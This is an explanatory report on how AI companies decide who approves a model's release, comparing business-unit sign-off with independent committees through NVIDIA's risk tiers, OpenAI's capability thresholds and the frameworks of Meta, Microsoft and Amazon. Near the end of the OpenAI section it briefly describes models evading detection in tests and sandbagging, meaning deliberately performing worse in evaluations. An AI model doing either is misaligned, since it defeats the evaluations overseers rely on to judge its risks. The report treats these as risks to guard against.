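# Who approves an AI model for release: business-unit sign-off and independent committees

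## How a release decision is made and who takes part

In a release decision, a company chooses whether to make an AI model available, hold it back, or release it with conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers. Safeguards reduce a powerful model's risks but don't remove them, so whoever decides to release it also accepts the remaining risk. At some companies, the head of the business unit that built the model makes this decision. Others send their riskiest models to a committee outside the unit. NVIDIA's published scheme provides for both, depending on a risk score.

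Outsiders know these arrangements mainly from frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out how companies assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's framework, such policies have since served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

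### From finished training to release

A hypothetical company has just finished training a general-purpose language model that can write software, answer questions about chemistry and biology, and carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The company hopes to sell access in six weeks.

Some of the work should be done before the release decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, the company decides how much risk it will tolerate. A company that sets this limit after seeing the test results can choose one that the model happens to meet.

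The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains a detailed public template for the later steps. The Commission published it in July 2025 as part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. It covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

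Testing comes first. Testers put sets of questions to the model, give it whole tasks, and attack it as a hostile user would (red-teaming). In an uplift study, they measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. The Commission's chapter also calls for open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, lists tests of safeguards, honesty, user wellbeing, capacity for sabotage and dangerous capabilities, among others. Suppose testers send the imagined model 400 requests for help with dangerous biology, and it gives useful answers to 60.

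Staff then write a risk assessment, which covers what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it is, and what the company has done about it. For example, Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, weighs the capabilities of its models against the measures in place to contain them. The risk estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against severity, or a range of numbers. Staff compare it with the limit from the planning stage. Under the Commission's chapter, they must also leave a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities and users may find ways around its safeguards.

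The imagined model gave 60 useful answers, which is over the limit. Engineers train it to refuse such requests, add a filter that screens questions and answers, and restrict early access to customers whose identity the company has checked. The testers send the 400 requests again and get six useful answers. Those six answers indicate residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, but do not measure it, because it also depends on how many people with bad intentions will use the model, how much the answers would help them, and which questions the testers did not think to ask.

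A company that follows the Commission's chapter may release a model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and go through the assessment again. The same rule applies to further development and to the company's own use of the model, so the question can arise well before launch. The company sends the EU's AI Office a report, normally by the day of release, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, and how it reached the decision, including whether outsiders had any influence on it. The chapter doesn't require the office to approve the model beforehand, so the decision rests with the company.

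After release, the company watches for signs that its judgement was wrong through user feedback, incident reports, payments to people who find flaws, and outside researchers with access to the model. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. It must report a serious incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if it involves a death, and fifteen if it causes other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The company may reconsider the release based on what it learns, and it can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. If it has let the public download the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies, so it cannot undo a mistaken approval.

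### Who can approve a release

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe the decision to deploy a model as a decisive moment for reducing risk. Seven kinds of people or bodies might make or share in that decision.

The engineering team knows the model's weaknesses best and has spent months trying to finish it. One level up, the head of the business unit runs the part of the company that builds or sells the model, and this executive's approval is called business-unit sign-off. The chief executive can settle a dispute between the unit and its critics, but usually has less time for the technical detail. A single risk officer is an executive whose main job is managing risk. For example, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

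The other candidates are groups. A staff committee consists of the company's own employees from several departments, such as research, security and law. A board committee consists of company or foundation directors who oversee safety decisions. Directors have real power because they can replace senior executives, but Schuett and colleagues point out that many work part-time and rely on management for information. An outside ethics board reviews decisions or gives advice, and most of its members do not work for the company. It may be a separate legal entity working under contract.

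Several of these parties may review a model before its release, but Stelling and colleagues found that in the published frameworks, executives typically make the final decision.

### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies have long faced a similar problem, and many use the three lines model to divide the work. The first line is the people who make and sell the product. They manage its risks from day to day and answer for the result. The second line is specialists in fields such as risk management and compliance, who support and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, a separate unit that checks whether the other two are doing their work properly. All three ultimately answer to a governing body, usually the board of directors.

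Britain's financial regulator described the approach in 2003, and it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The best-known version is the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The IIA replaced its earlier position paper with a new text on July 8, 2026 (*Statements of Position*, 2026). Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same.

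*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill each line at an AI company. In the first line, product managers and research leads would be responsible for the risks of their projects, and the executives in charge of research or product development would be ultimately responsible. A risk management team and a legal and compliance team would make up most of the second line. Few research labs had an internal audit team, the third line, at the time, so most would have to create one or assign the task to at least one person.

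In the imagined company, the product lead who wants to launch in six weeks owns the risk behind those six answers. A risk manager asks why the testers stopped at 400 requests and whether anyone tried the requests in another language. Months later, an internal auditor picks ten past releases and checks whether anyone answered questions like these.

Under this model, first-line staff own the risk because they know the product and can change it. If the risk belonged to a separate department, engineers could come to treat safety as that department's problem. The argument for a separate challenger is based on incentives. Schuett reports a criticism by Arndorfer and Minto, two writers on financial regulation, that companies have historically rewarded first-line staff for choosing profit over lower risk when the two conflicted. Someone with a launch date to meet may be the wrong person to judge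 the evidence alone, even if they judge it fairly. The European Commission applies the same reasoning in its chapter. Larger companies can satisfy the rule on responsibilities by, among other things, having an executive who does not also run research or product development support and monitor risk management.

This separation has limits. The IIA's earlier position paper stated that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they are part of management's own work. Independence here means how far a reviewer can reach, state and enforce an unwelcome conclusion without depending on those who want the release. Internal auditors are more independent because they answer to the board and take no management decisions. They are not on the list of possible approvers because an auditor who approved a release would be taking a management decision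 and would later have to audit it.

The model also fits awkwardly with approval by committee. In Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an essay from a risk-software company, the first line makes decisions, the second improves them, and the third gives assurance about how the company makes them. Schuett likewise counts a legal team as second line only if it has no decision-making power. On this reading, a staff committee that can stop a release is doing part of the first line's job. A company may have good reasons to give it that power, but someone else then needs to challenge the committee.

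### Binding and advisory review

A committee whose review is binding can stop a release, while an advisory committee can only make a recommendation. Suppose a committee reviews the imagined model and wants two more weeks of testing. The launch has to wait if the review is binding, but if it is advisory, the business-unit head can still launch on the planned date. A management decision to go against a reviewer's recommendation is called an override.

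The industry has both binding and advisory boards. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions, though about content on Facebook and Instagram rather than AI models. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leadership on AI. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that an ethics board with enough power might veto a release or at least delay it. A delay can be enough when two more weeks of testing would answer the open question.

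A body's influence depends only partly on whether it is formally advisory or holds a veto. Advice carries weight if it goes directly to directors who are willing to act on it, or if executives must explain in writing why they rejected it. A veto has little effect if the model never reaches the body that holds it, or if the reviewers see only part of the evidence. Reviewers in other industries also see partial evidence. Schuett cites research by Zhivitskaya, a scholar of risk oversight, on second-line staff who may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

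### Does it matter who approves?

If a business-unit head and an independent committee would release the same models at the same time and with the same safeguards, choosing between them changes little besides the paperwork.

Because their incentives differ, an independent committee would probably sometimes decide differently from a business unit. The difference may not always be large, or for the better. A committee may lack the skill to challenge the engineers, or may work from the same incomplete test results. An extra reviewer also takes time and money, and can make everyone else less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it, and critics of the three lines model similarly complain that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

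So far, experience from other industries helps less than one would expect. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the three lines model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. Researchers cannot easily assign companies at random to different structures, and companies that adopt the model implement it differently, which makes them hard to compare.

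AI companies are even harder to study from outside. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had published, and caution that a company's internal processes may be stronger or weaker than its public commitments suggest. Even a full record of a committee's votes may not show how much influence it has. If a committee has never stopped a release, it may approve whatever it is given, or engineers may fix their models beforehand because they expect it to object.

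## Sorting models into tiers that decide who must approve

A company that releases many models cannot study each one with the same care. In its sustainability report for the 2026 fiscal year, NVIDIA said it released nearly one new model or dataset a day on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. A committee of senior people could not keep up with that pace, so companies sort models into approval tiers, which are risk categories that determine who must approve a model before release.

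*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out NVIDIA's tiers. The model evaluator METR counts it as a frontier safety framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. NVIDIA's document has applied since August 2025, and the company does not appear to have replaced it, since its June 2026 sustainability report still links to it. NVIDIA and Microsoft published joint guidance in October 2026, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The guidance is for businesses that use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and does not replace NVIDIA's own approval rules.

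### How NVIDIA scores a model

Scoring starts in the design phase, before there is a trained model to test. Staff score the planned model from 1 to 5 on each of its intended use, its capabilities, and its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person. The highest of the three scores becomes the model risk (MR) score, which sets the tier. The table gives NVIDIA's examples, which are not exhaustive.

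| Tier | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, machine translation | Model only returns outputs to users or other software | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
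| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document safeguards and test results, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed risk assessment and approval by the business-unit leader |
| MR5 | No example given | Wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed risk assessment, approved by an independent committee |

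An agent is a program that takes actions as well as giving answers. It is deterministic if it always does the same thing in the same situation, and non-deterministic otherwise.

Because the highest score determines who must approve the model, a team cannot offset one dangerous feature with two harmless ones. The rule also gives odd results. Simkin and colleagues mention a camera system that monitors who enters a shop. If it acted without human approval, it would score 1 for retail, 1 for object detection and 5 for autonomy, so it would go to the committee. A system that identifies people for an army under human oversight scores 4 on all three and goes to the head of the business unit. No industry in the table scores above 4, so a military purpose alone never sends a model to the committee.

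Simkin and colleagues concede that such a simple method has reliability problems. They still consider it a better guide to risk than the amount of computing power behind a model, another common way to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

### Three models on the scale

Suppose a company wants to offer a general-purpose language model through a plain question-and-answer service. The model has no intended industry, which scores 1, and it only returns answers, which also scores 1. But users will ask it to do things nobody listed in advance, which counts as a wide variety of undefined capabilities, so the model is MR5 and a committee must approve it.

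A team could also describe the same model as generating text, which scores 2, or as having a wide variety of "distinct" capabilities, which scores 4. Depending on the description, the model either has no named approver or needs approval from the business-unit head or the committee. NVIDIA gives no test for telling distinct capabilities from undefined ones, so whoever fills in the form has considerable power over who approves the model.

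A text model that answers patients' messages and books their appointments as a non-deterministic agent scores 3 for healthcare, 2 for text generation and 3 for the agent, which makes it MR3. Engineers must document their safeguards and test results, and someone must review them periodically. NVIDIA does not name the reviewer or require anyone's approval before release. Bad advice from such an agent could seriously harm a patient, so a company copying the scheme may want a named approver at this level.

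In NVIDIA's own example, a product for transport is MR3. If its use changes to defence, it becomes MR4, and the business-unit leader must approve the new version before release even if its parameters haven't changed. The rule makes sense because the same error can matter more in a weapon than in a delivery van.

But it works only when NVIDIA knows about the change, and a customer who downloads a model may put it to a new use without telling anyone. A team also gets the lowest use score if it names no industry, so a team that truthfully answers "healthcare" faces more scrutiny than one that answers vaguely.

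### How the detailed assessment measures risk

Models in the top two tiers need a detailed risk assessment. Staff score each hazard before and after safeguards, using this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other inputs is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for worse hazards. A permanent hazard scores 2 for duration, and an instantaneous one scores 2 for speed of onset. Faults that stay hidden score 2 for detectability, and random ones score 2 for predictability. Results can range from 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 to 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

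NVIDIA's template for recording these scores has an example in which hostile prompts make a model produce disinformation. The hazard's score starts at 49, which is impossible on the published scale, and falls to 5 after safeguards.

No combination of values gives a score of 49. Each bracket can equal only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so doubling it gives 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 8. The frequency times the two doubled brackets would have to equal 4 × 49 = 196, which is 2 × 2 × 7 × 7, but no possible frequency or doubled bracket is a multiple of 7. The nearest possible score is 48, and the next one up is 64.

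The template lists a filter that blocks toxic prompts and so reduces likelihood, a cap on requests that slows the onset, and a hidden watermark that makes the output easier to detect. Together, these can lower the score from 48 to a residual 5, but only if the filter cuts the frequency value from the highest to the lowest. For example, 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48 could become 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5. If the filter only halved the frequency value, from 4 to 2, the residual score would be 10.

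The error is in a template, so it does not prove that NVIDIA's real assessments contain similar ones. But it suggests that an approver should ask for the five inputs behind each score, before and after safeguards, and redo the sum. An approver who sees only the two totals cannot tell that nearly everything depends on one filter.

A more serious weakness is that the formula has no term for how many people a hazard would hurt, or how badly. "Severity" here means only how long the hazard lasts and how fast it arrives. A hazard with a very low probability can score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it would kill thousands of people. A frequent but intermittent glitch can get the same score, 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1). Simkin and colleagues don't put much weight on the exact numbers and use them mainly to compare risks across models, but even a rough comparison will mislead if it leaves out the size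 of the harm.

NVIDIA also links the MR score to a maximum permissible harm but does not publish a limit for any tier, so an approver who receives a residual score of 5 has no published figure to compare it with.

### Moving a model down a tier

Ordinary safeguards do not lower the MR score. Simkin and colleagues give the example of software that lets an automated vehicle see the road, which stays at MR3 even if its perception is perfect and it has backups. The imagined company's model in the previous section would also stay at MR5, even though the company cut its useful answers about dangerous biology from 60 to six. This rule is sensible because, if safeguards lowered the tier, whether anyone else examined the model would depend on the engineers' own view of their work.

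A team can lower the score by restricting the model's use. The team tests the model within defined operating conditions, then adds technical limits that prevent its use outside them. In NVIDIA's example, the score drops from MR5 to MR4, so the head of the business unit makes the decision instead of the committee.

Suppose the imagined company turns its general-purpose model into an assistant for repairing factory machines, with software that rejects all other requests. Testers can examine that one job far more thoroughly than everything a general-purpose model might do. Fewer dangerous requests reach the model, and the committee has more time for models without such limits. Engineers who want quicker approval also have a reason to build narrower models, which may well be safer.

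But the unit can design the restriction, and if the restriction counts, the unit's own head approves the release. NVIDIA does not say who must confirm that the restriction works. A team could define the permitted use so broadly that it excludes almost nothing, or add a filter that users can get past by rewording a request. It could also launch a narrow product and widen it a little with each update. NVIDIA's rules call for a new assessment when operating conditions change, but someone has to decide that a small update counts as a change. Loan officers have re-entered data to clear a rating cutoff, and engineers facing a launch date may be tempted to do something similar.

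Restrictions are weaker still for downloadable models, because a user may be able to remove the software that enforces them. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that fewer ways to reduce risk remain once a model can be downloaded.

A company could close much of this gap by asking the committee to approve the restriction before the committee gives up the case. The committee would only need to check whether the limits hold, perhaps by having testers spend a few days trying to get the factory assistant to answer questions about pathogens. This check is much less work than a full review, and requiring it stops the unit from choosing its own approver.

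### What NVIDIA has disclosed about the committee

For MR5, NVIDIA requires approval by "an independent committee" and gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. The risk assessment does not name the members, explain what makes them independent, or specify what happens if they refuse approval. The team might be able to change the model and try again, or appeal to a senior executive, who might have the power to override the committee.

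According to NVIDIA's sustainability report, the committee is internal, and its members come from the engineering, business, research, public policy and legal departments. Some members therefore come from the parts of the company that build and sell models. They may have no stake in the particular model under review, but NVIDIA has published no rule that would ensure this.

The report also describes the committee as advising on generative AI development, yet an MR5 model supposedly cannot go ahead without a committee's approval. The committee may both advise and approve, or the report's wording may be loose. NVIDIA gives separate risk teams the authority to intervene in launch decisions but does not explain how their authority relates to the committee's.

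It is also unclear how often the committee has had to act. In August 2025, Simkin and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, which they defined as general-purpose models more capable than any in existence. Few models from any company would meet that definition. The scoring table is much broader. To reach MR5, a model needs only a wide variety of capabilities, which the table does not define, so a general-purpose model a year behind the best would still qualify.

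NVIDIA has become more ambitious since then. In March 2026, it launched a coalition with other AI companies to build open frontier-level models (NVIDIA, 2026). On December 1, it announced Nemotron 4 Super, a model for agents that it expects to release in early 2027, and advertised it as having "frontier accuracy". That marketing doesn't establish that the model would meet the 2025 definition, but the committee's membership and powers matter more now than when NVIDIA could present its top tier as a precaution for models it was not building.

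### Triggers based on measured capability

OpenAI sorts models by what they can do in tests. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research), and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

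In biology and chemistry, a High model gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires strong security for a High model in any of the three areas. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security.

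OpenAI staff check whether a model has crossed a threshold by running automated tests and comparing the results with levels set beforehand. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting tools, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. In the imagined company, they would compare the threshold with the 60 useful answers rather than the six that remained after safeguards. Like NVIDIA, OpenAI does not lower a model's category because of its safeguards. It then judges separately whether those safeguards are good enough.

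The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can ask for further evidence such as laboratory studies. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Reaching a higher threshold therefore changes the safeguards a model needs but not who approves it, whereas NVIDIA's tiers change the approver. A company could also use measured capability to decide who approves a model, such as by sending every High model to a board committee.

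In May 2026, OpenAI added a second scheme, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. It has tiers from 1 to 3 for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. For cyberattacks and biological threats, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical. But the definition of severe harm is much wider and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

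OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. At Tier 2, a model can do long, complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably escape detection across several kinds of test. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it expects to handle mainly by monitoring models after release.

These triggers rely on measurement but leave room for judgement. People can disagree about whether help is "meaningful", and OpenAI makes the final decision after weighing all the evidence. Because tests can miss abilities, OpenAI treats a result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and it has counted models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. A model may also perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If that happens, OpenAI plans to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on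 the model's abilities.

### Choosing between the triggers

A use-based trigger takes little work to apply, and it can be applied before training begins. The team can then plan for committee approval, and the committee can ask for particular tests while there is still time to run them. The trigger also covers models that could do ordinary but serious harm. The patient-messaging agent and the vehicle's perception software could both injure someone, but neither would be likely to reach OpenAI's High threshold, because neither helps anyone build a weapon, hack a network or speed up AI research.

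Sorting models by intended use works poorly for a model that people can use for almost anything. NVIDIA deals with this by putting models with undefined capabilities in the top tier. But this puts a weak chatbot in the same tier as the most powerful models, and if too many models reach the committee, it will have less time for the dangerous ones.

Capability tests can separate those two models. They are also harder to evade by describing a model favourably, provided the company sets the thresholds beforehand and someone outside the team checks the testing. For a downloadable model, capabilities are a better guide than the maker's intentions, because the maker cannot control how people use it.

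The main drawback of capability-based tiers is that the decisive results may arrive only after training, a few weeks before launch, when companies least want to add an approver. These tiers also cover only the dangers on the company's list. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, choosing to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse, so a model would not be rated High for being unusually persuasive.

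Each company already uses parts of the other's approach. OpenAI reassesses a model if it plans to release the parameters, let customers retrain it or add major features, because any of these can change how people use it. Simkin and colleagues describe NVIDIA's stress tests for severe hazards, and tighter limits on access to a model's parameters if the model shows frontier capabilities before release. They do not specify which test results, if any, would raise a model's MR score.

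A company that has the resources for both should probably score the intended use during design, test capabilities after training, and use the higher result to decide who approves. The patient-messaging agent would start at MR3. If tests later showed that it could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it would go to the committee, even though its intended use had not changed.

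## Approval by the head of the business unit

At NVIDIA, the head of the business unit approves models in the second-highest tier, MR4, based on a detailed risk assessment. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also leave release decisions to executives, though not always to the executive whose unit built the model. Their frameworks help show what happens between the final test and approval.

### From the file to the signature

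The engineers who built the model must contribute to the file, because they know what they changed and why, but someone else should be responsible for the file. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, that person is the Director of Alignment and Risk, who draws on staff from fields such as engineering, security, law and policy. They usually test the model without its safeguards first to determine how much protection it needs, and then assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

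Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its name with OpenAI's, is more specific about what the decision-makers should see: the assessments from before and after safeguards, and a recommendation. The recommendation must make the case that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers will be able to use the model securely. Testers must also record their assumptions and any doubts about their methods.

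A recommendation to release will naturally focus on the reasons to release, so the leader also needs the best evidence against releasing. In the imagined company from earlier, the file should include the text of the six useful answers about dangerous biology that got past the safeguards, as well as the count. It should also include any tester's written objection and an estimate of what two more weeks of testing would cost.

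The leader can then approve the model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. Microsoft's executives who accept the residual risk must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find the model's full capabilities and reduce its risks. This makes it harder for an executive to say later that testing was someone else's responsibility. The signed approval should also state the model's version, who may use it and which safeguards must stay on. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a later change falls outside the approval.

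Some changes should send the file back to the head of the business unit. Amazon retests a released model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities. Microsoft repeats its initial screening at least every six months, and its full assessment if the risk changes materially, for example because customers can now retrain the model. Meta updates its published report after a major incident, or if it releases the parameters of a model it previously kept on its own computers.

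These rules call for new tests and reports but don't clearly require a new signature, so a company copying them should add that requirement. They also depend on words such as "material" and "major", which a unit could interpret in its own favour. A fixed date or an incident is a harder trigger to dispute.

### Which executives decide

Of the three companies, Meta comes closest to business-unit sign-off. Its chief AI officer oversees the whole testing and safeguards process and approves releases. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta made Alexandr Wang its first chief AI officer in June 2025, when it gathered its AI businesses into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The approver therefore appears to be the executive in charge of building the models, unless Meta has since divided the job.

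The current version of Meta's framework, released in April (Meta, 2026), is inconsistent about who must approve a model. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. If either person's approval is enough, a team needs to convince only the more lenient of the two.

The director also reports to the Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for providing the director's staff, money and computing power. A director who wanted to stop a launch might have to oppose the person who controls those resources. Meta is developing a channel for employees to report breaches of the framework. Those reports will go to both executives and an internal governance team, so the Chief AI Officer would receive any complaint about their own decision. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework does not give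 it a vote on each release.

If a model crosses one of the danger thresholds in Amazon's framework, the testers report this to the senior vice president whose team developed the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon's "senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and decides whether to launch. The framework doesn't specify who these leaders are, or whether the senior vice president could launch the model over the Chief Security Officer's objection.

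At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme decide whether to release a model. Running that programme is a different job from building models, so their approval is not business-unit sign-off. However, they may delegate the decision, and Microsoft has published no limit on whom they may choose.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks, including earlier versions of Meta's and Microsoft's, and found it unclear at most of the companies who had the final decision or a veto. Meta's new version is clearer about who decides but does little to make that person independent of the launch.

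### Why a company might leave the decision with the unit

The head of a business unit knows which customers are waiting for the model, which safeguards they will accept and which engineers could fix a fault. A reviewer from another department can ask for a better filter, but the unit's head can reassign engineers to build it, or drop the riskiest feature and launch the rest on time.

Sign-off by the unit's head also makes one person accountable for the result. If a committee approves a release that goes badly, each member can say they relied on the others, and the unit's head can say the committee approved it. When the head alone signs, the board knows whom to question. This helps only if the board does question the head, and if the head's career or pay depends on the answer.

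Finally, one executive can decide in an afternoon, while a committee has to schedule a meeting first. Speed helps the company earn money sooner, but it also matters for safety, because if every new version needs a committee's approval, a version that fixes a dangerous fault has to wait too.

### How incentives change the acceptable risk

The main objection is that a unit may receive most of the benefit from a launch and bear little of the harm. Suppose, for example, that a launch will earn the unit $20 million but might cause $2 billion of harm. Suppose also that the company would eventually pay for all of that harm, and that everyone agrees on how likely it is.

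A launch is worthwhile on average if the gain exceeds the harm multiplied by its probability. The highest acceptable probability of harm is therefore the gain divided by the harm. People who count different shares of the gain and the harm will reach different limits.

| Who decides | Gain they count | Harm they count | Highest chance of harm they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company as a whole | $20 million | $2 billion | 1% |
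| Unit head, charged with 5% of the harm | $20 million | $100 million | 20% |
| Committee that gives the launch a tenth of its value | $2 million | $2 billion | 0.1% |

Suppose the chance of harm is 10%. The unit expects to earn $20 million and be charged $10 million, so its head approves. The company as a whole expects $200 million of harm for the same $20 million. This loss can happen even if the head read the whole file and answered every question honestly, because it comes from how the company divides its costs.

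The committee makes the opposite mistake. If the chance of harm is 0.5%, the expected harm is $10 million and the launch is worthwhile, but the committee rejects it. Its members might get the blame for a disaster and no credit for a successful product, so they have little reason to take even a sensible risk.

In this example, the leader's mistakes can cost much more than the committee's. Approving a launch just below the 20% limit costs the company about $380 million on average, while the committee's worst refusal, just above 0.1%, costs it about $18 million. About 21 of those refusals would cost as much as the one bad approval, and a company may have many launches with a small chance of harm and very few with a large one. It therefore needs to know how risky its launches usually are before it decides which mistake to worry about.

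If people outside the company would bear half of the harm without compensation, the company would count only $1 billion of it and accept a 2% chance. Fixing the unit's incentives would not change that. The unit's head may also underestimate the risk, because people easily believe that a product they want to launch is safe. A leader who uses the correct 1% limit but estimates the probability of harm at a quarter of its true value will approve launches with up to a 4% chance of harm.

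### Remedies that keep the leader in charge

One remedy is to charge the unit for more of the harm. If it pays for half, the leader's limit falls from 20% to 2%, and if it pays for all of it, the limit falls to 1%, the same as the company's. However, few units could pay $2 billion, and the leader may have changed jobs before the bill arrives. It can also be hard to work out how much each unit owes. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by US states and territories about the safety of teenagers on its platforms. According to Protiviti's *Beyond Meta* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, the settlement includes up to $17.1 billion in payments and concerns design choices across Facebook and Instagram. Dividing that bill among the teams behind each feature would be close to guesswork.

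A company could instead charge the unit before the launch, as an insurer would. At a 3% chance of harm, the charge in the example would be $60 million, and the leader would drop a launch worth $20 million. At 0.5%, the charge would be $10 million, and the launch would go ahead. The leader still decides, but someone outside the unit has to estimate the probability, because the unit would save money by underestimating it. That estimate may be little better than a guess for the rare disasters that matter most.

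Delayed bonuses put the leader's own pay at risk. Suppose the launch adds $200,000 to the leader's bonus, and the company holds back $1 million of the leader's pay for several years. The leader loses that $1 million if the harm occurs. The leader's personal limit is again 20% ($200,000 divided by $1 million). Lowering it to 1% would require holding back $20 million. Delayed pay is therefore better suited to moderate harms that appear within a few years than to catastrophes that cost far more than anyone's salary.

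A company can also ask the leader to sign a personal attestation that they have read the file, believe the risk is within the limit and know of no important evidence missing from the file. Microsoft's good-faith duty is similar, although it concerns the staff's work more than the leader's own knowledge. An attestation makes it riskier for the leader to hide a bad test result, but it does not change what the leader gains from a launch. It could also encourage leaders to avoid asking questions whose answers they would have to disclose.

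The remaining option is to require a second signature before launch. When two people must agree, the stricter person's limit applies. If the second person shares the unit's bonus scheme, both may accept a 20% chance of harm, and the extra signature adds no protection. If the second person thinks like the committee in the example, the limit drops to 0.1%, and the company loses good launches. A second signature works best when the person giving it gains nothing from the launch but still has some reason to want the company to succeed.

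Amazon sends test results to its security chief and legal counsel, which is close to requiring a second signature, but its framework does not let either of them refuse a release. Banks offer more direct evidence, since researchers have compared loans approved with and without risk managers. For an AI company that wants to keep the unit's head in charge, a second signature is probably the most practical remedy, because it takes effect before any harm occurs and nobody has to estimate the financial cost of a catastrophe.

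### Meta's automated product reviews

In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned, according to internal documents, to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which cover product changes in general, including new features and updates to existing apps. *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that people had previously done nearly all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, and that the plan extended to areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

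Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them before launch. People can still review high-risk cases, but EMARKETER, a market research firm, reported that they would not do so by default. It also cited a report that privacy teams might lose authority to delay launches. The product team would then have more control over launches, because many would no longer need approval from someone outside the team. The changes would not apply in the European Union, which requires more oversight.

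Meta disputed NPR's account. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that people write the rules in advance and the software applies them. For example, the software could check a new product against rules for deleting data. Cases that the software flags, or that the rules don't cover, go to a person. A spokesperson told Burleigh that automation was for low-risk decisions, and neither confirmed nor denied the details of NPR's report.

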